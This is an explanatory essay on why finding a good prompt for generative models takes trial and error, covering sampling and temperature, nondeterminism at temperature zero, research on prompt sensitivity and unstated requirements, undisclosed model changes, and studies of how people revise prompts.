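# Prompt engineering as trial and error, and the limits of the text prompt as a user interface

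## What is a prompt, and why does finding a good one take trial and error?

A prompt is the text, sometimes with images or files attached, that a person gives a generative model to obtain an output. A generative model is a trained system that produces content such as text (OpenAI's GPT models) or images (Midjourney). Prompt engineering is the work of writing, testing and revising prompts until the outputs are good enough. People mostly find a working prompt by trying versions and looking at the results, although the word "engineering" suggests rules for predicting what a design will do.

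Finding a good prompt takes trial and error partly because the same prompt can produce different outputs. A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. The program running the model then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This random selection is called sampling. Most image generators start from random noise and turn it step by step into a picture that fits the prompt, so different noise gives a different picture.

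Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less random. At temperature T, the program in effect raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. Close to zero, the most likely token is chosen almost every time. This makes an answer more repeatable, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is good or let the user know beforehand what it will be.

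### From research method to public interface

Until about 2020, getting a language model to do a new task usually meant training it further on examples of that task. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, popularized another way: researchers described the task in text, and the model continued the text. *How to Prompt?* (Dang, Mecke and colleagues, 2022) uses translation to illustrate the types of prompt. A zero-shot prompt only asks for a sentence to be translated into German, while a one-shot or few-shot prompt also includes one or more examples, which may improve the result. Researchers used prompts to test what a model could do without special training. Dang and colleagues noted that prompting also let people with no technical background make their own tools by describing them, but that for most of these people, writing an effective prompt was largely trial and error, helped by tips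 from blogs and forums.

Text prompts changed image generation even more. According to *An overview of Generative AI*, a talk at CBMM, a research center at MIT, the image models of 2019 already made fairly good pictures but gave users no easy way to control them. Someone who wanted a picture of a cute dog in a sushi house would have had to search such a model for hundreds of years. With a text prompt, the user can type that request.

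ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave the general public the same kind of text box. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, who were making 1.5 billion images a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes a ChatGPT product lead's interview with the newsletter Big Technology.

### The search problem

A user who revises a prompt is conducting a search, and the search has a simple mathematical form. The user wants the text x that maximizes

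E[u(y)], with y drawn from p(y | x).

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model produces y when it receives x, at the temperature the user or the company has set. The function u measures how much the user values each output. The expectation, E[u(y)], is the average of that value over all the outputs the prompt could produce, weighted by their probabilities. If the user cares only whether an output is acceptable, u is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other, and E[u(y)] is the prompt's success rate.

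Nobody can list all the outputs a real prompt might produce, so the user has to estimate how well it works on average from a few random ones, and so small a sample is unreliable. Suppose one prompt succeeds 20% of the time and another 40%, and a user tries each once. In 32% of cases (0.4 × 0.8) only the better prompt succeeds, and the user rightly keeps it. In 12% (0.2 × 0.6) only the worse one succeeds, and the user keeps the wrong prompt. In the remaining 56% both succeed or both fail, so the user can't tell which is better. Tools that limit the number of attempts make the estimate even less reliable. In *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts* (2026), a study of people using 3D model generators, credit limits shaped how several participants, especially casual users, went about their trial and error.

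The function u is also hard to specify. A person who wants a warmer tone or a moodier picture can often recognize it on sight without being able to say in advance what would count. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) attributes much repeated prompting to such preferences, which are subjective or depend on context, so users keep trying prompts to get closer to a target they never fully state.

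Researchers with a well-defined task can also end up working by trial and error. In *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?* (2025), one researcher wanted two language models to generate commands for the game. The researcher ran a first prompt over a whole dataset, judged the outputs partly by numbers and partly by eye, then revised the prompt and ran it again, going through five prompts in all. Testing each prompt on many cases gives a far better estimate of its average performance than a single try does, but the researcher still stopped only when personally satisfied with the results.

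### One good picture, or a prompt that works every time

How much a low success rate matters depends on what the output is for. Suppose a prompt succeeds with probability p = 20% on each try, independently of the others. The first success then takes 1/p tries on average, or five. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 67% for five tries and 89% for ten. These are good odds for someone who needs a picture only once. They can settle for a prompt that usually fails, because they only have to wait through the failures and recognize a success when it appears.

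When a company builds a prompt into a program that answers customers, nobody picks the best of ten answers, so every answer has to be good. If a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is p^n. For the 20% prompt and ten customers, that is about one in ten million. Even a prompt that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred uses without a failure, and raising that chance to 95% requires a success rate of about 99.95%. A few trials cannot establish a rate that high, because a prompt that fails one time in twenty still has a 60% chance of passing ten trials in a row.

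These sums assume that every try carries the same independent risk, but real failures are less evenly spread. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, six times each. They computed two scores. If c of n answers to a question are right, the first score is the chance that at least one of k answers picked from them is right, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), and the second is the chance that all k are right, C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With k = 4, a question that a model answers correctly five times out of six scores 100% on the first and 33% on the second.

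The most reliable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If each try had an independent 2.2% risk of failure, at least one of four tries would have succeeded practically always, and all four would have succeeded 91.5% of the time. The measured figures were 97.9% and 97.5%. Its failures therefore came mostly from a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time, and asking again hardly helped. Weaker models were less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 68.7% on a single try, 83.6% for at least one success in four tries, and 52.6% for four out of four. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which requires all sixteen answers across four closely related questions to be right. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall on this score came from questions that a model failed on all six runs.

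The benchmark kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so it overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. But it does show that retrying helps when the output varies from run to run, and that the user has to reword a prompt that fails the same way every time.

### The refrigerator with two dials

To change the words on purpose, a user needs some idea of what the change will do. Designers call this a conceptual model, which Norman (2013) describes in *The Design of Everyday Things* as a highly simplified explanation of how something works. It can be incomplete or even inaccurate as long as it is useful, and a good one lets people predict the effects of their actions.

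Norman's standard example of a bad one is a refrigerator he used to own, which Maneesh Agrawala, a computer scientist at Stanford, uses to explain the trouble with prompts. The refrigerator had a freezer and a fresh-food compartment, with a dial labeled for each, so a user would naturally assume that each dial set the temperature of its own compartment. But there was only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One dial adjusted the thermostat, and the other divided the cold air between the compartments.

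An example with invented numbers shows why people struggle with this. Suppose the unit produces 10 units of cooling and sends 60% to the freezer, so the freezer gets 6 and the fresh food gets 4. The owner wants the freezer a little warmer, which means 5 units, and the fresh food unchanged. Turning down the total until the freezer gets 5 leaves the fresh food with only 3.3. Changing the split until the freezer gets 5 gives the fresh food 5 as well, which makes it too cold. The owner needs a total of 9 with 56% going to the freezer, but someone who believes there are two separate coolers would have no reason to try that combination. The manual also told owners to wait 24 hours after each adjustment for the temperature to settle.

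Norman thought the right conceptual model of his refrigerator would have made life much easier, yet he admits that even when he was convinced he had it, he could not set the temperatures accurately because he could not discover which dial did what. Landay (2024), in *Conceptual Models & Interface Metaphors*, a Stanford lecture that uses the same refrigerator, suggests making the controls fit either what customers already believe or the actual machine. A critique on the website Essence of Software argues that the second repair would achieve nothing, because relabeling the dials "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio" would make the labels true but still leave the owner without a suitable control. That goes a little far, since true labels would at least tell the owner which way to turn each dial. But prompts have the same problem of understanding without control. Someone can understand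 that an image model shapes noise into a picture and still not know which words will move a tree to the left.

Agrawala (2025), in *Unpredictable Black Boxes are Terrible Interfaces*, holds that users of generative models cannot form a predictive conceptual model at all. They write a prompt, run the model, adjust the prompt and repeat until the output is suitable. A prompt can contain any words in any order, whereas the refrigerator had two dials. But feedback usually comes much sooner than the refrigerator's, which took until the next day, and this makes the guessing bearable.

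Studies of users partly support him. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* reports interviews from 2026 with 20 users of the assistant Copilot, almost all of whom had developed their own strategy for writing prompts. The strategies often conflicted. Some participants described everything in as much detail as possible, believing that a detailed prompt brings a detailed answer, while others divided a task into short prompts because they believed that long ones cause details to be missed. They had learned mainly by trial and error, and when Copilot didn't give them what they wanted, they frequently blamed their own wording. The group was small, with an average age of 25, and each strategy may well be right for some tasks. Still, using these assistants had evidently not given participants a shared understanding of how the assistants work.

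In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), novices generating 3D environments often used their early prompts to test the system. Several began with a broad or minimal description to see how it would respond. One wondered whether to "write like story or also working with broken English."

### Twenty-one versions of a church

Agrawala, an expert in computer graphics, went through 21 iterations trying to make a picture of Stanford Memorial Church in the style of *Blade Runner*, the 1982 film set in a rainy, neon-lit Los Angeles. *Designing Generative AI for Iteration* (Agrawala, 2023) shows five of these iterations, and the prompts changed as follows.

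| Iteration | New in the prompt | Gone from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The church, neon signage, *Blade Runner* style | |
| 3 | The university's main quad, palm trees | Neon signage |
| 8 | Night, rain, a night market with food stalls, neon signs | |
| 17 | Neon signs like those of downtown Tokyo | *Blade Runner* style |
| 21 | Food stalls of the hot-dog chain Japadog, "neo tokyo," *Blade Runner* again, "film still illustration" | Downtown Tokyo |

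Some of this is ordinary design work. The first prompt contains no rain and no market, so Agrawala's idea of the picture, u, seems to have developed as he looked at results. But he also took the neon and the film out of the prompt and later put them back, which he would have had little reason to do if he had known beforehand what each phrase would contribute. Nor could he have told from the wording whether the model would recognize a name as obscure as Japadog, or whether asking for the whole quad would shrink the church. And unless he held the random noise fixed, every run changed both the noise and the wording, so he could not tell which had caused even a clear improvement.

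The architect Kory Bieg told WashU, the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, that he began a project called "Housing Blocks" with the prompt "camouflage" and was surprised when the first images featured tanks and artillery. He continued for four or five thousand iterations.

### Starting afresh and keeping what is right

Each of Agrawala's prompts keeps many of the words of the one before, but the pictures may not improve as steadily as the prompts seem to. When the model draws the whole image again, a church that looked right in one version can look wrong in the next. Agrawala therefore distinguishes trial and error, in which each try starts over, from refinement, in which each step keeps what was already right.

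Inpainting is a simple example of refinement. The user marks a region of an image and writes a prompt for that region alone, and the model redraws it. The rest of the image "remains almost the same," according to slides for a graphics course (Stanford, 2026).

A simplified example shows how many tries this saves. Suppose a picture must get five things right, and each comes out right half the time, independently of the rest. Starting afresh each time takes 32 tries on average to get all five right. A user who can keep the good parts needs about six, because the first draw gets two or three things right and each remaining fault takes two tries on average to fix. With ten requirements, the averages are 1,024 and 11. Real requirements are not independent, and real edits disturb their surroundings a little, so the true advantage is probably smaller. But each added requirement multiplies the number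 of tries needed when starting afresh, while only adding to the number needed when refining.

In *Making is Decision Making*, Agrawala (2025) still lists consistency from one iteration to the next among the features that generative tools should provide, even though tools such as inpainting exist. These tools also repair only a single output y and leave the prompt x unchanged, which is enough for one picture of a church. A company whose prompt must handle thousands of different customer letters has to improve the prompt itself, and a new wording that fixes the answer to one letter can spoil the answer to another.

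## Why is it hard to predict what a prompt will do?

An unexpected output can have four causes. They need different remedies but look alike to the user, who sees only an unwanted answer.

| Cause | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | The same prompt gives different outputs | Submit the prompt several times without changing anything |
| Prompt sensitivity | Prompts that mean the same to a human reader give different outputs | Reword the prompt, keep the task and the answer format the same, and run each wording several times |
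| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves open something the user cares about | Add the missing requirement and see whether the outputs now meet it |
| Changed model | The company running the model alters it between one use and the next | Save some prompts with their outputs and rerun them later |

All these tests need repeated runs, because run-to-run variation can be mistaken for any of the other causes. Suppose one wording succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and another in 9 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about 30% of the time.

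A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, separates the effect of wording from the variation between runs:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | P]) + E[Var(Y | P)]

Here Y is the score of one output and P is the wording. The first term measures how much the average score differs between wordings, and the second measures how much scores vary between runs of the same wording. Suppose a user tries two wordings equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.17, so wording accounts for only 19% of the variance in single results, even though one wording is far better than the other.

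Researchers can separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation only by running each wording several times. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt sensitivity, tests each question and wording only once, so it presents its figure for the effect of wording as an upper limit that may include some run-to-run variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance on creative tasks to sampling. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, warns that changes to the model look like noise in data from a single moment, and that auditors have to test for them separately.

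### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. In a test reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers submitted "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City."

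The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer kept only three significant digits and had to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the last 4 gives 1,230 again after rounding. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

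Rounding makes answers vary only when the order of a calculation changes, because repeating it in the same order gives the same errors. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the fastest order of addition depends on the size of the batch, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the chosen token only when the two highest scores are close. But one changed token can change the rest of the answer, because the model bases everything after it on a different text.

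Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that companies use to run models has begun to include such routines, although the type and number of processors can also change an answer at temperature zero. Developers sometimes fix the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that this makes the sampling repeatable but does not prevent differences in rounding.

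### Ten identical answers

Even a prompt that gives the same answer every time can be hard to predict, because the user doesn't know what a small edit will do. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of genes whose activity differed between lung tumors and nearby lymph nodes. For each gene, the table listed the size of the difference and the strength of the statistical evidence for it. From 127 borderline genes, the models had to pick the 20 most likely to show a real difference. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero, and each model gave nearly the same list every time.

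Riasat then compared two versions of the prompt. One asked the models to use both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence. The other asked them to rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. When the prompt changed, GPT-5.2 kept 17 of its 20 genes, Claude Opus 4.5 kept all 20, and Gemini 3 kept only 3. Gemini's ten earlier lists were nearly identical, so there was no reason to expect from them that a two-line edit would replace most of the genes.

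The comparison is an imperfect test of prompt sensitivity because the two prompts state different ranking rules, so a model that follows instructions should change its list. Riasat calls the prompts semantically equivalent but acknowledges that they may ask for slightly different priorities. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting two prompts as variants only if the task, answer format and scoring stay the same. Sorting the 127 genes by size would have given the correct list for the second prompt. The first prompt has no single correct list because it doesn't say how much weight each criterion should get. Gemini's large change may therefore have been right, and Claude's unchanged list may mean that it didn't apply the new rule.

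A stable answer can also be wrong. In another of Riasat's ranking tasks, Claude consistently returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table.

### How a rewording changes a probability

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) look for the cause of this unpredictability inside the model. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, then transforms these lists through a series of layers. The list for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

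This makes it possible to cut the model at any layer and treat the layers after the cut as a function. Its input is the hidden state h, and its output is log π(y | h), the natural logarithm of the probability that the next token is y. In the multiple-choice tests that Liu and Chu used, y was the letter of the correct answer.

Now take two prompts that mean the same, with hidden states h₀ and h₁, and let Δh be the difference h₁ − h₀. If Δh is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve by a straight line near one point, gives

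Δ log π ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · Δh.

The gradient, ∇ log π, lists how quickly the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes. The dot means that each entry of the gradient multiplies the matching entry of Δh, and the results are added up. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum can never be larger than the product of the two lists' lengths, so to the same approximation

|Δ log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ · ‖Δh‖.

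If the right-hand side is close to zero, the two prompts must give the answer almost the same probability. That could happen because the hidden states are close together or because the output hardly depends on the hidden state.

A fairly small change in log probability can change a model's answer. If rewording a prompt raises an answer's log probability by 0.4, its probability is multiplied by e^0.4, or about 1.49, and rises from 45% to about 67%. If there is only one other possible answer, its probability falls from 55% to about 33%. At temperature zero, the model would always give that other answer to the original prompt and the first answer to the reworded one.

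Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models, using 500 questions from each dataset and 12 templates (fixed wording into which different questions are inserted). In Llama3.2-3B, one of Meta's small models, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still rose. In contrast, an image classifier moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, so these prompts can produce different outputs.

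An upper bound alone does not show that outputs differ. Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.1 and the hidden states are 70 apart. The bound is then 7, which allows a probability to change by a factor of more than 1,000. But if Δh is almost perpendicular to the gradient, with a cosine of 0.02, the estimated change is only 0.14, or a factor of 1.15. The straight-line approximation also becomes less reliable as the distance grows.

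The comparison with the image classifier also has a weakness. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's lists to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They did not scale the language models' hidden states in the same way, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Hidden states usually get longer in later layers, which would increase the distances between them even if their directions stayed equally similar.

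An experiment by Liu and Chu provides more direct evidence. They ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with that of an equivalent prompt, and let the model finish the calculation. In Qwen1.5-4B, without the replacement, the log probability of the correct answer differed by an average of 2.49 between equivalent prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The difference shrank in all 11 models and on all four multiple-choice datasets.

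The experiment confirms that a prompt's wording affects the output through differences in hidden states. This is expected, since copying a prompt's complete internal state would make the rest of the calculation the same. The experiment does not explain why training gives equivalent prompts such different hidden states.

Some of the measured sensitivity may also come from the templates. Three of the 12 tell the model to reply with A, B, C or D, while others only ask the question and list the options. Given one of those, a model could begin its reply with a word instead of a letter, which would lower the letter's probability even if the answer were the same. The models were also far smaller than most that people use today. The largest had about 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

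One result is still useful for choosing what to edit. Typing errors generally changed the hidden states more than stray spaces, capitals and punctuation did, and those changed them more than synonyms did. A misspelling that a reader may hardly notice can split a word into quite different tokens.

### Why no template is best everywhere

If some wordings were simply better than others, users could learn them once and apply them everywhere. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, tested this by comparing two gaps. The first is the difference between the average scores of the best and worst templates on a whole dataset. For the second, Sadrieh found the best and worst template for each question separately and averaged those differences. The share of the sensitivity that comes from the combination of template and question is

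1 − (gap for the whole dataset) / (average gap for single questions).

Suppose the best template scores 70% on a dataset and the worst 50%, a gap of 20 points, while the gap between the best and worst templates on a single question averages 50 points. The share of the single-question gap that disappears when scores are averaged over the dataset is 1 − 20/50, or 60%. It would be zero if the same template were best and the same template worst on every question, and 100% if all templates had the same average score but succeeded on different questions.

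The share averaged 54% across 11 datasets and four models. Sadrieh describes it as the part of per-example variability that the interaction between phrasing and example explains, although it is a ratio of gaps and not a share of statistical variance. It exceeded 70% on two sets of language-understanding problems. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible ending for a passage, it was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on almost every question. The share was also lower in the larger model of each family, at 41% versus 66% for Qwen and 53% versus 57% for Llama.

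The measure is likely to be high when there are many templates, because when a model is nearly undecided on a question, one odd template out of 15 is enough to produce a large gap. Even so, a template that does better than others on average still does worse on many questions, so a user who tests it on only a few may learn mostly about those questions.

### Training the sensitivity away

Sadrieh also tried to make models less sensitive to wording by training them on several phrasings of the same question. Training calculates an adjustment for each parameter, which can differ between phrasings. For 57% of the parameters in the smaller Llama model, at least two phrasings produced adjustments in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the adjustments, and these conflicts canceled out about a fifth of the adjustments' size.

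Sadrieh adapted two model-merging methods. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest fifth of the adjustments for each phrasing. For each parameter, it then checks whether the positive or negative adjustments have the larger total size and averages only those. If the adjustments from three phrasings are +3, +2 and −1, a plain average gives about 1.3, while Prompt-TIES leaves out the −1 and gives 2.5. Prompt-DARE instead discards a random fifth and scales up the rest, then averages them in the same way as Prompt-TIES.

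In the two small models, with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, these methods roughly halved the variance between phrasings of the same question. The small Llama model became somewhat less accurate, while the small Qwen model became both more accurate and more consistent. The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh had trained those with LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and suspects that merging works poorly with it. The experiment therefore can't show whether LoRA or model size caused the failure.

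More consistent answers were not always better. Sadrieh examined six questions on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially erratic. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong. The share of sensitivity due to the combination of template and question also barely changed, averaging 50.5% with Prompt-TIES and 53.5% with ordinary training on shuffled phrasings.

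### What the prompt leaves out

Some surprises come from requirements that the user never stated. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that these omissions aren't random, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates missing information from ambiguity. A model can notice the competing meanings in an ambiguous request. But a question about the right dose of a medicine can be clear even when it omits the patient's weight, and a model can answer it confidently using a weight that nobody mentioned.

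*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi et al., 2025) measures how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. In one example, the prompt for a travel adviser asks for a friendly tone and personalized suggestions, and a customer requests a seven-day trip to China in July. The prompt doesn't specify whether the answer should mention visas or warn about the weather, so answers vary on these points across models and prompts.

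The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining computer code and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of the 20 requirements for its task. Programs and language models checked the outputs against all 20. The language models' checks agreed with human judgments 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, the outputs met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as weather warnings. Users are also most likely to miss these conditional requirements when testing a prompt, because a few trial runs may never include a situation where they apply.

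Compliance with unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as compliance with stated ones. When the researchers compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text, because the model already produced it, would have gotten it less often with the same prompt.

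The study may overstate how much this matters to users. A language model suggested many of the requirements, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three people considered important, so some of the failures might not have bothered anyone. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025.

Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models meet each one less reliably when there are many. Outputs met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85% of the time on average, and Llama-3.3-70B 79.7%. If every requirement had the same independent chance of being met, an output would meet all 19 about 78% of the time if that chance were 98.7%, but less than 5% of the time if it were 85%. Some requirements conflict, but Yang and colleagues found large drops even where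 they saw no obvious conflict.

A model could instead ask the user what is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents on questions with details left out. These agents search for information in several steps before writing an answer. When they noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of four conditions, these answers lost more quality than those where the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the missing detail mattered most, so stating them did not necessarily make the answers worse, and it at least lets the user see what to correct.

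### A different model under the same name

Users can choose when to switch to a model with a new name, but companies also change models without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test of 189 endpoints, the addresses to which programs send prompts for a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested one token from each endpoint and compared its log probabilities with earlier ones. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so customers might have expected to get exactly the published version. One provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly but couldn't share details.

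Such a test detects that something has changed, but the answers may be no worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, cost savings and new infrastructure among the reasons for changes. A company can also edit the system prompt, the instructions it adds before the user's text, without changing the model. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had three incidents in 2025 involving modified system prompts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) notes that the configuration behind even a dated model name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", can change while the name stays the same.

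*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* uses the near ties that make answers vary at temperature zero to detect changes to a model. The researchers search for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, submit them repeatedly and record how often each token appears. Even a slight change to the model can shift that proportion sharply. They tried this on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of other methods.

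Users can't always tell which model answered a prompt. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The router takes into account how complex the request seems and what the user says they want. Adding "think carefully" to a prompt can therefore send it to a different model, so a user who gets a better answer can't easily tell whether the new words improved the prompt or only changed which model received it.

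## How do people search for prompts in practice?

Finding out why a prompt failed requires running it repeatedly and changing one thing at a time. Researchers who watch people write prompts seldom see them do either. The best-known observations come from *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023). The team built BotDesigner, a tool for making GPT-3 chatbots by writing instructions in ordinary language. It let users test prompts systematically on a range of possible conversations, including unexpected ones. Ten people tried to make a tutorial chatbot with it. Four were professional programmers, three were amateur programmers, and three had little or no programming experience, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with co-author Qian Yang.

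The participants tried whatever change occurred to them and ignored the systematic testing feature. A single answer could convince them that a prompt worked or didn't. They also expected the model to take instructions as a person would. Repeating an instruction made GPT-3 more likely to follow it, but participants were reluctant to repeat themselves even after the researchers told them it helped. Yang says repetition felt impolite to them.

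Ten people is a small group, and GPT-3 is a very old model. Inexperience doesn't explain all of the difficulty, though. In *Herding AI Cats* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and a team of experts used BotDesigner to make a chatbot that gave cooking instructions. They could often get a prompt for one specific behavior to work, but its success depended heavily on its phrasing and its position in the overall prompt. Prompts that worked separately sometimes failed when combined, and it was very hard to get GPT-3 to say that it didn't know something. The experts also had to try things out, but the novices lacked a reliable way of learning from their attempts.

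### Asking PowerPoint questions without PowerPoint words

In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) gave 16 people, none of them AI experts, tasks in PowerPoint and Excel, such as making an animated project timeline. Each participant did two tasks with a plain GPT-4 assistant and two with a version that looked things up in the software's documentation and suggested improvements to the user's prompts.

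Ten of the 16 participants started with the kind of question they would type into a search engine, such as "how to animate in Microsoft PowerPoint." Four pasted in the whole task description. Eleven had trouble because they didn't know the software's terms for what they wanted, and they often spent long stretches on trial and error. One tried words like "flip" and "move," and couldn't tell whether the prompt, the computer or the assistant's answer was at fault. Two split a task into steps and asked about each one, and they got the help they needed.

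Experts rated the improved assistant's instructions as more accurate (for PowerPoint, 64% versus 38%). No participant finished a task, but the average share completed rose from 35% to 45% in PowerPoint and from 40% to 55% in Excel. These increases were not significant, though with only 16 participants the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

Participants also had trouble recognizing wrong answers. When one asked how to make a shape move in a zigzag, the plain assistant recommended a "zigzag" menu option that did not exist. The participant searched for it and wondered why "all the burden" of finding it fell on the user. Ten participants struggled to match incorrect instructions to the real menus, and only three realized that the assistant might be wrong.

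Knowing the right terms may matter less than these episodes suggest. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether beginning programming students failed to get working code from language models because they lacked technical vocabulary or because they didn't understand how much information the model needed. An experiment on vocabulary indicated that poor wording was correlated with failure but didn't cause it. The amount of information in a prompt predicted success, and students got stuck making trivial edits that added none. This may not fully apply to PowerPoint, where the right term is often also the name of the menu option the user has to find.

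### 1,523 edits

Professionals also make many edits that add no information. Desmond and Brachman (2024), in *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise*, examined three weeks of logs from 2023 from an internal IBM platform where employees could try prompts with various models. They classified 1,523 edits from 57 sessions in which someone kept working toward one task. They selected sessions with a lot of editing, so the sample can't show how common such persistence was.

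About 40% of edits, the most common kind, reworded part of the prompt but kept its meaning the same or similar. A user who runs each version only once can't tell whether such an edit helped. The comparison is even harder when users change several things at once, as they did in 22% of edits. Nearly half of these combined new instructions with a change to the context, such as a different document or question. One in five edits also came with a change of settings. Users changed the model in more sessions than any other setting, and the median session involved three models.

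About 11% of edits undid or redid an earlier one. Desmond and Brachman suggest that people may have forgotten what they had already tried or been unsure what would help. Some may have been restoring a better version, but the logs don't record the reasons for edits.

For *Promptify*, Brade, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed six people who had posted repeatedly in a Reddit forum about Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. They had learned by imitating prompts that others shared on Reddit, YouTube and the chat service Discord. One needed three months to make something satisfying. Because the model's output is partly random, all six generated 30 to 50 images at a time and picked from them, though those with slower computers generated two to ten at a time while they were still revising the prompt.

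One of the six was more careful and, before adding a new keyword to a personal collection, generated one set of images with the keyword and another without it. Changing one thing and comparing several outputs is the right kind of test, and it takes no technical knowledge.

### What users were doing in 2026

Models have improved greatly since these early studies, but people who build chatbots still do little systematic testing. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 87 people working in higher education who took an online AI course that covered prompt engineering and how to evaluate a model's answers. Participants then built 214 chatbots by writing instructions on a no-code platform. The researchers used a language model to classify more than 17,000 messages to these chatbots and their replies, and checked a sample by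 hand.

The builders repeatedly tested and refined only 14% of the chatbots. They ran a few tests on 29% and explored 39% casually, with messages such as "teach me something." The remaining 19% got little or no testing. The platform didn't keep earlier versions of the prompts, so the researchers had to infer refinement from the conversations and may have missed some.

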